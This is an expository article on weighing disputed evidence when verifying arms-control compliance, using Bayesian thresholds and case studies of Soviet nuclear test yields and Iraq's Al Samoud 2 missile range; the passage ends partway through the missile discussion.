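# Weighing disputed test data in verifying compliance with agreements and safety claims

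## Evidence, inference and standards of proof in compliance disputes

Arms control treaties, pollution rules and companies' safety promises all depend on someone checking compliance. A government counts another government's missiles, a regulator measures exhaust emissions, and an AI developer tests a model under its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and how it will respond to each level of them. Sometimes the parties agree that a test took place but dispute what it shows. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether Soviet underground nuclear tests had exceeded an agreed limit on explosive power, and American and Russian officials later disagreed over the 9M729 missile. The vocabulary for such disputes comes mostly from nuclear arms control, and a little comes from mathematics on how strong evidence should be before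 anyone acts on it.

### Monitoring, verification and findings

Monitoring means collecting data about what a party has done. Verification means judging from those data whether the party has kept its agreement, or whether its claim is true. A compliance finding is a formal conclusion that a party has or has not met an obligation. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article on the organisations that oversee arms control treaties, distinguishes monitoring from verification in the same way and places the judgment at the political level. Usage is looser elsewhere. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute, and VERTIC, a London verification centre, counts gathering information as part of verification.

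*Verification*, a mid-1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a sequence of steps that begins with monitoring. The data are then processed, as when a satellite's infrared record of a missile plume is converted into figures for temperature, speed and altitude. Specialists analyse the figures by the rules of their discipline, and someone identifies the event as a violation or as something else. Officials then evaluate how much it matters and, finally, respond. The later steps involve more professional judgment and are more politically sensitive. By the evaluation stage, people tend to agree on what the evidence shows but disagree on what it means.

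Attempts to identify a violation rarely produce a definite yes or no. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, barred either side from changing a missile's throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. SIPRI suggested that the techniques of the day might establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. An official who reported a violation on such a measurement would have been about as likely to be wrong as right.

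Separating monitoring from the finding also affects how inspectors behave. Under the bilateral nuclear treaties, an inspection team could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft's reasons are that fieldwork becomes less confrontational and that a finding may need information from sources the team does not have.

### Disputes over data, inference and rules

Suppose that two towns share a river, and that the upstream town has agreed to pump no more than 100 litres a second.

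A meter on the pump reads 108, but the upstream town says a flood damaged the meter a week earlier. The towns disagree about whether the reading is accurate, and an engineer could probably settle the dispute by recalibrating the meter.

Parties can agree on a measurement but dispute what to infer from it. Suppose two towns agree that the river below an unmetered pump fell by four centimetres overnight. The downstream town blames heavy pumping, while the upstream town blames a hard frost in the hills. Measuring the river again would not settle the dispute, but the pump's electricity bill might.

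Both towns accept that the pump ran at 108 litres a second for one hour and at 60 for the rest of the day. Their agreement does not specify whether the limit of 100 applies at every moment or to the daily average. Measurement cannot settle what the rule means, so the towns will have to negotiate or find a judge.

People in compliance disputes often confuse disagreements about data, inference and treaty wording. In the 1980s the White House published a list of twelve Soviet violations or "likely" violations, and the Arms Control Association, a private group that favoured arms control, answered it point by point. O'Neill (1991) compared the two documents in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. Six of the disputes were mainly factual, including those over the size of nuclear tests and the cause of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Two were about treaty wording,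 such as what counted as "rapid" reloading of a missile interceptor. Two mixed fact and wording, and two fitted neither description. O'Neill's "factual" group combines unsound data with doubtful inference, although the two need different remedies.

Secrecy can prolong a dispute about a rule for years. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits to the ground in flight, except where encryption impeded verification. American officials complained that Soviet encryption did impede it. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, Soviet delegates reportedly asked which data the Americans needed and were not getting. The Americans were reluctant to answer because doing so would have revealed how they intercepted telemetry and the limits of their capabilities. The two governments therefore could not settle what "impede" meant, although neither doubted that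 the Soviets were encrypting telemetry.

The same book sorts alleged violations by cause, from deliberate attempts to gain military advantage, through negligence and disputed interpretations of a treaty, to poor information that suggests a breach where none occurred. An accuser who has seen only the suspicious event may not know which cause applies.

### Adequate and effective verification

No monitoring system catches everything, so governments have had to decide how much checking is enough. In the 1970s, the United States required "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration changed this to "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the new standard as a more stringent test that emphasized on-site inspection.

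The usual definition of "effective" verification comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator under Reagan. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, quotes him as saying that verification is effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, Secretary of State under the first President Bush, added that it should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate danger.

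"Adequate" and "effective" verification are closer in meaning than the politics around them suggests. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) trace the aim of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond back to the talks of the 1970s, when "adequate" was still the official term. The main change in the 1980s seems to have been how much inspection the US government wanted before it would consider that aim met. Even then, Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence in the monitoring of the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles.

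Whether verification passes this test depends partly on the party under observation. Ford considered a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear bombs. If China had 200 to 300 weapons, he reasoned, secretly making material for another 30 would not entirely upset the strategic balance. For a country with no weapons, material for one or two would matter a great deal. The same instruments could therefore verify the ban effectively in one country but not in another. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) also considers history. Its three questions are whether a cheat could defeat the available means of detection, whether the treaty suits the other parties' past record and the consequences of a breach, and whether remedies exist that would work in time.

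*Verification of compliance*, section 2577 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far the parts of an arms control agreement can be verified, and on any serious loss of the capacity to verify one already in force. The Secretary must assume that the other side could use every means of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could alter its standard practices to impede verification. This assumption applies only to whether the United States could detect a violation, so it is not a presumption that one has occurred. It does give American negotiators a reason to list forbidden kinds of concealment in the text. In 1999 Congress changed the section's opening, which had referred to ensuring that agreements could be "adequately verified", to say only "verified".

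The obvious weakness of worst-case reasoning is that a sufficiently inventive critic can make any agreement fail. SIPRI dismissed an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 multiple-warhead missiles in ordinary-looking industrial buildings around the country. It proposed instead, as a working hypothesis, that the more a violation would matter militarily, the harder it would be to keep secret. This is plausible for missiles 25 metres long, which need factories, crews and command links. It is much less reassuring where a small quantity is enough to matter, as in Ford's case of the country with no weapons.

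### Graded findings and legal standards

A government that suspects a breach can express different degrees of certainty. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), an annual report to Congress, uses "violation" only for conduct that the United States has determined breaches a binding obligation. It uses "compliance concern" when there is reason to believe that a state may not have complied but factual or legal uncertainty remains, and "adherence" for political commitments that are not legally binding. According to its entry on Burma, the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but the United States remained concerned about Burma's lack of openness on past nuclear work.

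The White House charges of the 1980s used the phrase "likely violation", which falls between a concern and a violation. None of these labels has a numerical definition. A "compliance concern" may rest on either factual or legal doubt, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether better data would resolve the concern.

Courts and official inquiries have their own scale of standards of proof. "Reasonable grounds to believe", at the lower end, requires enough reliable information for a careful person to think that something happened, even if other explanations remain possible. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard. "Balance of probabilities", the normal standard in civil lawsuits, requires that the claim be more likely true than not; American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. "Beyond reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction, requires that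 no sensible alternative remain. The burden of proof, by contrast, determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Arms control treaties generally specify neither the standard nor the burden, so a government can apply a low standard to accusations against its rival and a high one to accusations against itself without breaking any rule.

### Bayes' rule and the action threshold

Probability theory gives a way to say what a standard of proof does. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

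posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a violation are the probability that the party cheated divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are an observer's odds before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of seeing that evidence if the party cheated divided by the probability of seeing it if the party complied. A seismic record that is three times as likely if the party cheated as if it complied has a likelihood ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers the odds of a violation.

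Belief alone does not determine what to do. O'Neill has the observer attach a value to each of four outcomes (accusing a cheat, accusing an innocent party, letting a cheat go, leaving an innocent party alone) and choose whichever course has the higher expected value. The comparison reduces to two costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to accuse an innocent party than to leave it alone. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to let a cheat go than to accuse it. If p is the probability of a violation, acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because acting is a mistake only if the party complied. Doing nothing carries an expected cost of pM. Acting is the better choice when

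pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and so

p > F/(F + M)

If an observer thinks a missed violation is four times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1 and M = 4), the threshold is 1/5. The observer should then act on a one-in-five chance of a violation, even though the accused party is probably innocent at that level of evidence.

The legal standards roughly fit the same formula. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, which is the balance of probabilities. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies F = 10 and M = 1, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91. The threshold also depends on the action being considered. Asking for an explanation or an extra inspection does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so F is small and a weak suspicion is enough. Withdrawing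 from a treaty on a false alarm could do great harm. A government can therefore reasonably demand an inspection but decline to announce a violation on the same evidence.

Suppose two honest observers have the same data, agree that its likelihood ratio is 3, and both use the threshold of 0.2. They differ only in what they believed beforehand.

| | Trusting observer | Wary observer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a violation | 0.05 | 0.30 |
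| Prior odds | 1 to 19 | 3 to 7 |
| Posterior odds | 3 to 19 | 9 to 7 |
| Posterior probability | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Acts at a threshold of 0.2? | No | Yes |
| Likelihood ratio needed to act | above 4.75 | above 0.58 |

The bottom row matters most because it shows that any evidence with a likelihood ratio between 0.58 and 4.75 leaves the two observers on opposite sides of the threshold. The wary observer was already above it before the test, and will act even if the evidence points mildly towards innocence. In practice, this observer has put the burden of proof on the accused. O'Neill points out that such prior beliefs may come from real experience of the other side rather than from prejudice or stubbornness. The two observers will reach the same decision only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the difference between their prior beliefs.

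Observers can also disagree because they assign different costs. If two governments both put the probability of a violation at 0.3, one with F = 1 and M = 4 should act, while one that values the treaty highly and sets F = M should not. They can also differ over the likelihood ratio, because its denominator, the chance of seeing this evidence from an innocent party, depends on how well an observer knows the innocent explanations. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some argued that the sea there was too rough for anyone to choose it for a test. O'Neill notes the reply that such an implausible site would make a tester more confident of escaping accusation. In his model, raising the cost of cheating does make cheating less likely, but the answer is not obvious from the argument alone.

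A monitoring agency can reduce false alarms by making its instruments or analysts less sensitive, as SIPRI explains, but it will then miss more real events. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, described a scale on which a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence". An agency could reach 100 per cent by declaring a violation every day. O'Neill proposes plotting the rate of correct accusations against the rate of false ones at every possible threshold for declaring a violation. The resulting curve describes the monitoring system, while an observer's prior beliefs and view of how serious each kind of error is determine only which point on the curve to choose.

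His most surprising result is that better monitoring can leave an observer less sure. In his worked example, F and M are equal, and a crude detector signals "guilty" in 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of innocent cases. An improved detector has rates of 76 and 10 per cent. The other side knows about the improvement, and its probability of cheating falls from 53 to 12 per cent. A "guilty" signal from the improved detector has a likelihood ratio of 7.6, but the prior odds of cheating are only about 0.13, so the observer is left at almost exactly even odds. The same signal from the crude detector meant a 63 per cent probability of guilt. The observer is still better off with the improved detector, because there is far less cheating. The example is constructed and assumes an opponent who calculates carefully, but it undercuts the demand, common among Reagan's officials, that a good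 treaty should yield unambiguous evidence.

### Who decides

In most agreements, each state sets and applies the threshold of proof for itself, or a joint commission or an international body with inspectors does so.

According to Podvig and Woolf, the American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear treaties set up no independent organisation to rule on compliance, so each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. Each collected data with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, and later through data exchanges and inspections. In Washington, the State Department drafts the annual findings from intelligence reports, with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence. A state that makes its own judgments can use its most secret sources, but it also assesses its own compliance. The State Department found the United States in compliance with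 all its own obligations in 2024. Other countries may not accept such verdicts, and Ifft thinks that, after the failure to find banned weapons in Iraq, most of the world gives more credence to respected international bodies than to any single government.

A joint commission lets the parties compare their judgments in private. The first was the Standing Consultative Commission, which dated from the 1972 agreements, and each later treaty that limited American and Russian missiles through inspections had an equivalent. The commission for the 1991 START treaty produced more than 100 agreements and joint statements, most of them on technical matters. But when the two sides disagree, there is no casting vote to settle the matter. In 1983 American delegates complained to the Standing Consultative Commission about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty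 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Soviet officials answered that it tracked objects in space, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. The dispute ended when the Soviet Union admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf conclude that success in these cases depends more on political will than on technical argument. The last nuclear arms pact between the two countries expired in February 2026 (Associated Press, 2026), ending the main use of such commissions.

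International bodies suit agreements with many members, most of which have no satellites. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical ones. Their inspectors supply facts, and a board or council of member states makes the finding. The board or council can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind states in a way that its own do not. A finding may still lead to no action. The atomic agency's board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly in 2003, and neither had acted when Ifft wrote.

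These bodies may need only one good piece of evidence to establish non-compliance, but a clean inspection can never quite establish compliance, because the inspectors may have gone to the wrong site or on the wrong day, and governments may have withheld what they knew. Ifft therefore advises caution in certifying that a state is compliant. He also criticizes governments that tell international bodies to avoid compliance judgments and then complain when those bodies do not find a state non-compliant.

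## Soviet nuclear test yields and the 150-kiloton limit

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A 1963 treaty already prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The 150-kiloton limit was roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

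Timerbaev (2007) recounts in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the two delegations left the limit blank in the draft text for their leaders to fill in. Seismology had little influence on the choice. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these three limits.

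The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, so each side had almost two years to test larger weapons first. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. They also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

The treaty was harder to verify while it remained unratified. The original protocol required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. US senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Until 1988, the Soviet Union did not share the data that would have helped.

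### From seismic waves to kilotons

Analysts estimate the yield of a distant underground test mainly from its P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and usually reach a station first. They measure the largest amplitude A in the first few seconds of the recording, divide it by the wave's period T, take the logarithm and add a correction C for distance:

m = log10(A/T) + C

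The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. A second formula relates magnitude to the yield Y in kilotons:

m = a + b·log10(Y)

The constants a and b must be estimated from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The slope b describes how fast magnitude grows with yield. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, which depends on the rock at the test site and along the path the seismic waves travel.

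The mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference in magnitude the bias.

The US government classified its own constants. For illustration, take a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Kazakhstan, which are in line with the open literature, and a bias of 0.35, which makes a equal to 4.10 in Nevada. A lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons then has a magnitude of

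m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(150) = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08

An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to that magnitude gets

log10(Y) = (6.08 − 4.10)/0.75 = 2.64, so Y ≈ 440 kilotons

The error depends only on the bias and the slope. A bias of 0.35 and a slope of 0.75 multiply every estimate by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. Even a mistake of 0.1 in the bias changes the estimated yield by more than a third.

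American scientists had seen the Nevada formula overestimate the yield of one of their own tests. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island in a test called LONGSHOT, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, that error corresponds to a bias of about 0.43 magnitude units.

Estimating the bias for Kazakhstan was harder, because no American had measured a Soviet explosion of known yield. The fullest public account of the evidence is *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Surface waves travel along the top of the Earth and largely bypass the hot mantle, so seismologists compared Soviet and Nevada explosions that produced surface waves of equal size. Their P waves differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Measurements of heat flow and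 electrical conductivity also pointed to a hot mantle under the western United States. All of this evidence was indirect, but several independent methods gave similar answers.

### The "likely violation" findings

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force network that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the network's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. But it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

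In the illustration above, applying half the correction leaves 0.175 units of bias, so a 150-kiloton test still looks like one of about 257 kilotons. The panel had in effect decided that missing a violation was worse than raising a false alarm. That preference is defensible when a government is deciding whether to act, but building it into the measurement made lawful tests near the limit look like violations. An official who saw only the final figure could not tell how much of it came from caution.

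The Reagan administration made its accusation public. The White House directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (December 1985) reaffirmed an earlier finding that "a number of tests constitute a likely violation" of the treaty. It did not specify how many tests, what their yields were or how likely a violation was. Reagan (1987) told Congress in March, in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, that the finding stood while the government reviewed its methods of estimating yield. His second report of 1987 under that title, in December, postponed the update until the following spring. It added that one test that year had been worrying enough for the United States to raise it with Moscow.

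The accusers had two main pieces of seismic evidence. Several explosions at Shagan River, part of the Kazakh site, had P-wave magnitudes significantly larger than those of American 150-kiloton tests. The largest explosions there also grew markedly about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had been testing up to the limit before then, it must have been exceeding the limit ever since.

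Some of them also distrusted the bias correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in March 1984, accused the Carter administration of adopting the correction in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow. It complained that recalculation had made tests that appeared to be around 300 kilotons compliant. A correction that removes an awkward accusation deserves scrutiny, but LONGSHOT had shown the need for one nine years before the treaty, and seismologists had published the comparison of P waves with surface waves in 1972. With the illustrative constants, a test that appears to be 300 kilotons without correction is actually about 100 kilotons.

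The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out other possible explanations for the growth in test size. Soviet officials may have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island site. A similar pattern had appeared at the Kazakh site in the two years before the treaty. The argument also depends on the early tests having been at the limit, which nobody had shown.

The argument over magnitudes turned almost entirely on the size of the bias. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a value of 0.35 to calculate the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The agency reproduced their results:

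| Date of test | Yield from P waves (kilotons) | Yield including surface waves, where measured (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | no surface-wave figure |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | no surface-wave figure |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | no surface-wave figure |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 | no surface-wave figure |

The P-wave estimates average 153 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing up to a limit of 150. With half the bias correction and the same slope of 0.75, they would average about 260. Sykes and his colleagues chose the full correction of 0.35 because it made the P waves agree with the surface waves, so the table does not independently test that value. The closeness of the six figures is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that Soviet testers were observing some ceiling. If that ceiling was not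 the treaty's, they must have had another reason to keep stopping at the same size.

### Random scatter near the limit

Even a perfect bias correction would leave some tests looking too large, because each estimate also contains random error that varies from one explosion to the next. In the 1980s officials usually described American estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that the true yield should lie between half and double the best estimate 95% of the time.

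If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the yield estimates will be above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, using a method with factor-of-two uncertainty, 20 such tests would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. One high estimate in a long series is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and the distribution of all the estimates is more informative. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had estimated yields above the limit, as did about the same number of American ones. Milo Nordyke, who ran the verification programme at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Senate in February 1987 that statistical studies there were consistent with Soviet observance of the limit.

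The agency compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit. A reading of 160 kilotons against a limit of 150 is like driving 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, for which the police do not normally write a ticket. The agency thought an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons would be needed to conclude that a violation was likely.

Officials often drew the opposite lesson from the uncertainty. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told two Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. That figure is the upper end of the 95 percent range, but his wording makes it sound almost certain. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less is under 1 in 40. The chance that two such tests would both be estimated that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000.

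Those last two figures assume that the errors are independent, and the administration had a better case against that assumption than its critics usually allowed. An error in the bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction. If the United States had overcorrected, a whole series of illegal tests could have looked legal, and further tests would not have exposed the violations. The agency itself attributed most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near the limit to systematic errors of this kind. The obvious remedy was to calibrate the estimates by recording an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site, which would have helped both to detect violations and to clear the Soviet Union if it was complying.

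The administration instead treated the uncertainty as evidence of a violation. In June 1988 William Burns, director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the evidence as a whole had strengthened the finding of a likely violation. Asked to explain, he said that the aim was to verify "beyond reasonable doubt" that the Soviet Union was complying, and that the United States called a violation likely because it could not yet do so. He was requiring the same standard of proof for compliance that criminal courts require for guilt. A measurement too imprecise to distinguish compliance from cheating has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should not have changed his earlier opinion.

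Burns may also have had secret evidence. But a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel had concluded that seismic data were the most reliable way to estimate Soviet yields, so other sources were unlikely to outweigh them.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan's preferred remedy was CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. Larger explosions drive faster shock waves, so analysts can work out the yield from the speed and the properties of the rock. They call this a hydrodynamic method because the rock behaves like a fluid in the first moments after the explosion.

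The administration claimed an accuracy of a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. It described the method as a direct measurement, but the estimates depend on the distance between bomb and cable and on which data analysts use. An error of one metre in that distance can change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. For one American test in granite, with a yield of 62 kilotons, the average estimate was 110 or 60 kilotons depending on how wide a slice of the recording analysts used. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could also reach a factor of 1.3 once the Soviet site had been calibrated, without the need for foreign technicians at every test.

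The agency also noted that the US government had considered accuracy to within a factor of two adequate in 1974 but was asking for a factor of 1.3 by the late 1980s. Many people suspected that officials had chosen the new figure because it was the accuracy CORRTEX could achieve.

Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX to use up time. The method works only at announced tests, so it would be useless for policing a ban. They cite Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some people in government regarded such limitations as virtues. Both Van der Vink and Paine were involved in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. Gaffney's statement is harder to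 discount because he opposed a test ban.

In July 1987 Soviet negotiators offered to let American scientists measure a Soviet test with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments, in return for the same access in Nevada. The offer was some evidence of compliance, because the measurements would help calibrate the formula for estimating yields from seismic recordings. Applying that formula to recordings of earlier tests would have helped expose any cheating over the previous decade.

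The two governments agreed on the details in May 1988 and called the project the Joint Verification Experiment. It consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. According to *Lab-to-Lab*, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, both sides measured the yield on site at each test.

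The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX cables at the Nevada test had given readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured the explosion at 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. The State Department insisted that the test had conformed to the treaty, and it was probably right, since the CORRTEX readings are within a factor of 1.3 of 140. American officials were making the same allowance for measurement error that seismologists had been asking them to make for Soviet tests.

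Reagan, by contrast, said in a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. The US government did not release the yield of the Soviet explosion, although the Soviet side had given permission, according to van der Vink and Paine. Outside seismologists therefore could not use the best calibration point available.

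In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk, and Ringdal (1989) compared some of them with recordings from a seismic array in Norway. For four of the explosions, yields estimated from a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust were within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. This is a small sample, and the published figures were the Soviet Union's own. Still, the array was thousands of kilometres away, and its estimates were as close to those figures as the accuracy claimed for measurements from a cable ten metres from the bomb.

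### The 1990 protocol and ratification

The United States softened its accusation as yield measurements improved. In its first compliance report, in February 1990, the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

In September 1990, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* ruled out any major Soviet violation. The committee, which had access to classified evidence, reported that on-site calibration, new analytical methods and better knowledge of Soviet geology had helped lower yield estimates for both past and current tests. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, for which it saw no clear military reason. No court or joint body ever ruled on whether the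 Soviet Union had complied, and the United States never formally cleared it.

The committee nevertheless thought that uncertainty about Soviet compliance was reason enough to negotiate stricter verification. That position is easier to defend than the "likely violation" finding, because asking for better measurements requires much weaker evidence than making a public accusation.

George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol on 1 June 1990. It allowed on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons and, for tests above 50 kilotons, gave the other side the right to make hydrodynamic measurements at the site and seismic measurements from within the testing country. These lower thresholds made large violations much harder to hide, because a country that cheated now had to make an explosion look smaller than 35 kilotons rather than 150. The committee considered a 300-kiloton test muffled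 in a huge underground cavity. Digging the cavity would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States might still have detected it.

The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

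## Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile and the 150-kilometre limit

The argument over Soviet test yields lasted more than a decade, largely because American analysts had to estimate the yields from a distance. Inspectors from the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) had much better data on Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile. Iraq reported that the missile had flown further than the 150 kilometres the Security Council allowed, but denied that those flights showed the missile's real range.

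### The range limit and the inspectors' powers

The Security Council set the limit in resolution 687 of April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq could still build shorter-range missiles under UN monitoring. Later that year the Council approved a monitoring plan in resolution 715. According to UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005), the plan extended the ban to any delivery system capable of exceeding 150 kilometres "regardless of payload". The payload is what a missile carries, mainly the warhead.

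UNMOVIC, chaired by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, began work in Iraq on 27 November 2002, four years after the previous inspectors left. According to its quarterly report to the Council, *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003), its teams made more than 550 unannounced inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February, and Iraq nearly always let them in promptly. Unlike the international nuclear and chemical inspectorates, UNMOVIC itself decided whether a missile was banned and ordered its destruction.

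Iraq bore the burden of proof. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 required it to declare all its weapons programmes. In a working document of 6 March, UNMOVIC (2003) made Iraq responsible for giving inspectors confidence that its declarations were correct and complete.

### Iraq's test flights

Iraq's 12,000-page declaration, submitted on 7 December 2002, contained little new information about banned weapons, but it described two new missiles, the liquid-fuelled Al Samoud 2 and the solid-fuelled Al Fatah. According to the UNMOVIC working document, Iraq had flown the Al Samoud 2 in 23 tests. Thirteen flights went beyond 150 kilometres, and the longest covered 183 kilometres, 22 per cent over the limit. The longest Al Fatah flight was 161 kilometres.

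In a speech quoted in Fox News' *U.N. Inspectors Watch Test Fire of Missile Engine*, Blix said Iraqi officials had told him that the final range of both missiles would be under 150 kilometres. According to Dawn's *Iraq may lose Al Samoud II* (2003), the officials said some missiles had flown too far because engineers had tested them without warheads or guidance systems.

The physics behind this explanation is sound. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile's greatest range R depends on its speed v when the engine stops and on the acceleration of gravity g:

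R = v²/g

Because range grows with the square of speed, a missile needs only about 10 per cent more speed to fly 183 kilometres instead of 150. The speed in turn depends on the exhaust speed u and on how much lighter the missile becomes as it burns its fuel:

v = u × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

A hypothetical missile weighs 2,000 kilograms at launch, including 1,000 of fuel and 300 of payload. The ratio of its launch mass to its mass without fuel is 2,000/1,000 = 2, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.69. Without the payload, the ratio is 1,700/700 = 2.43, and its logarithm is 0.89. The missile ends up 28 per cent faster and flies about 64 per cent further, so a range of 150 kilometres becomes nearly 250. These figures are only rough, because a real missile loses speed to gravity and air resistance while its engine burns. But missing weight could plausibly account for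 an extra 33 kilometres.

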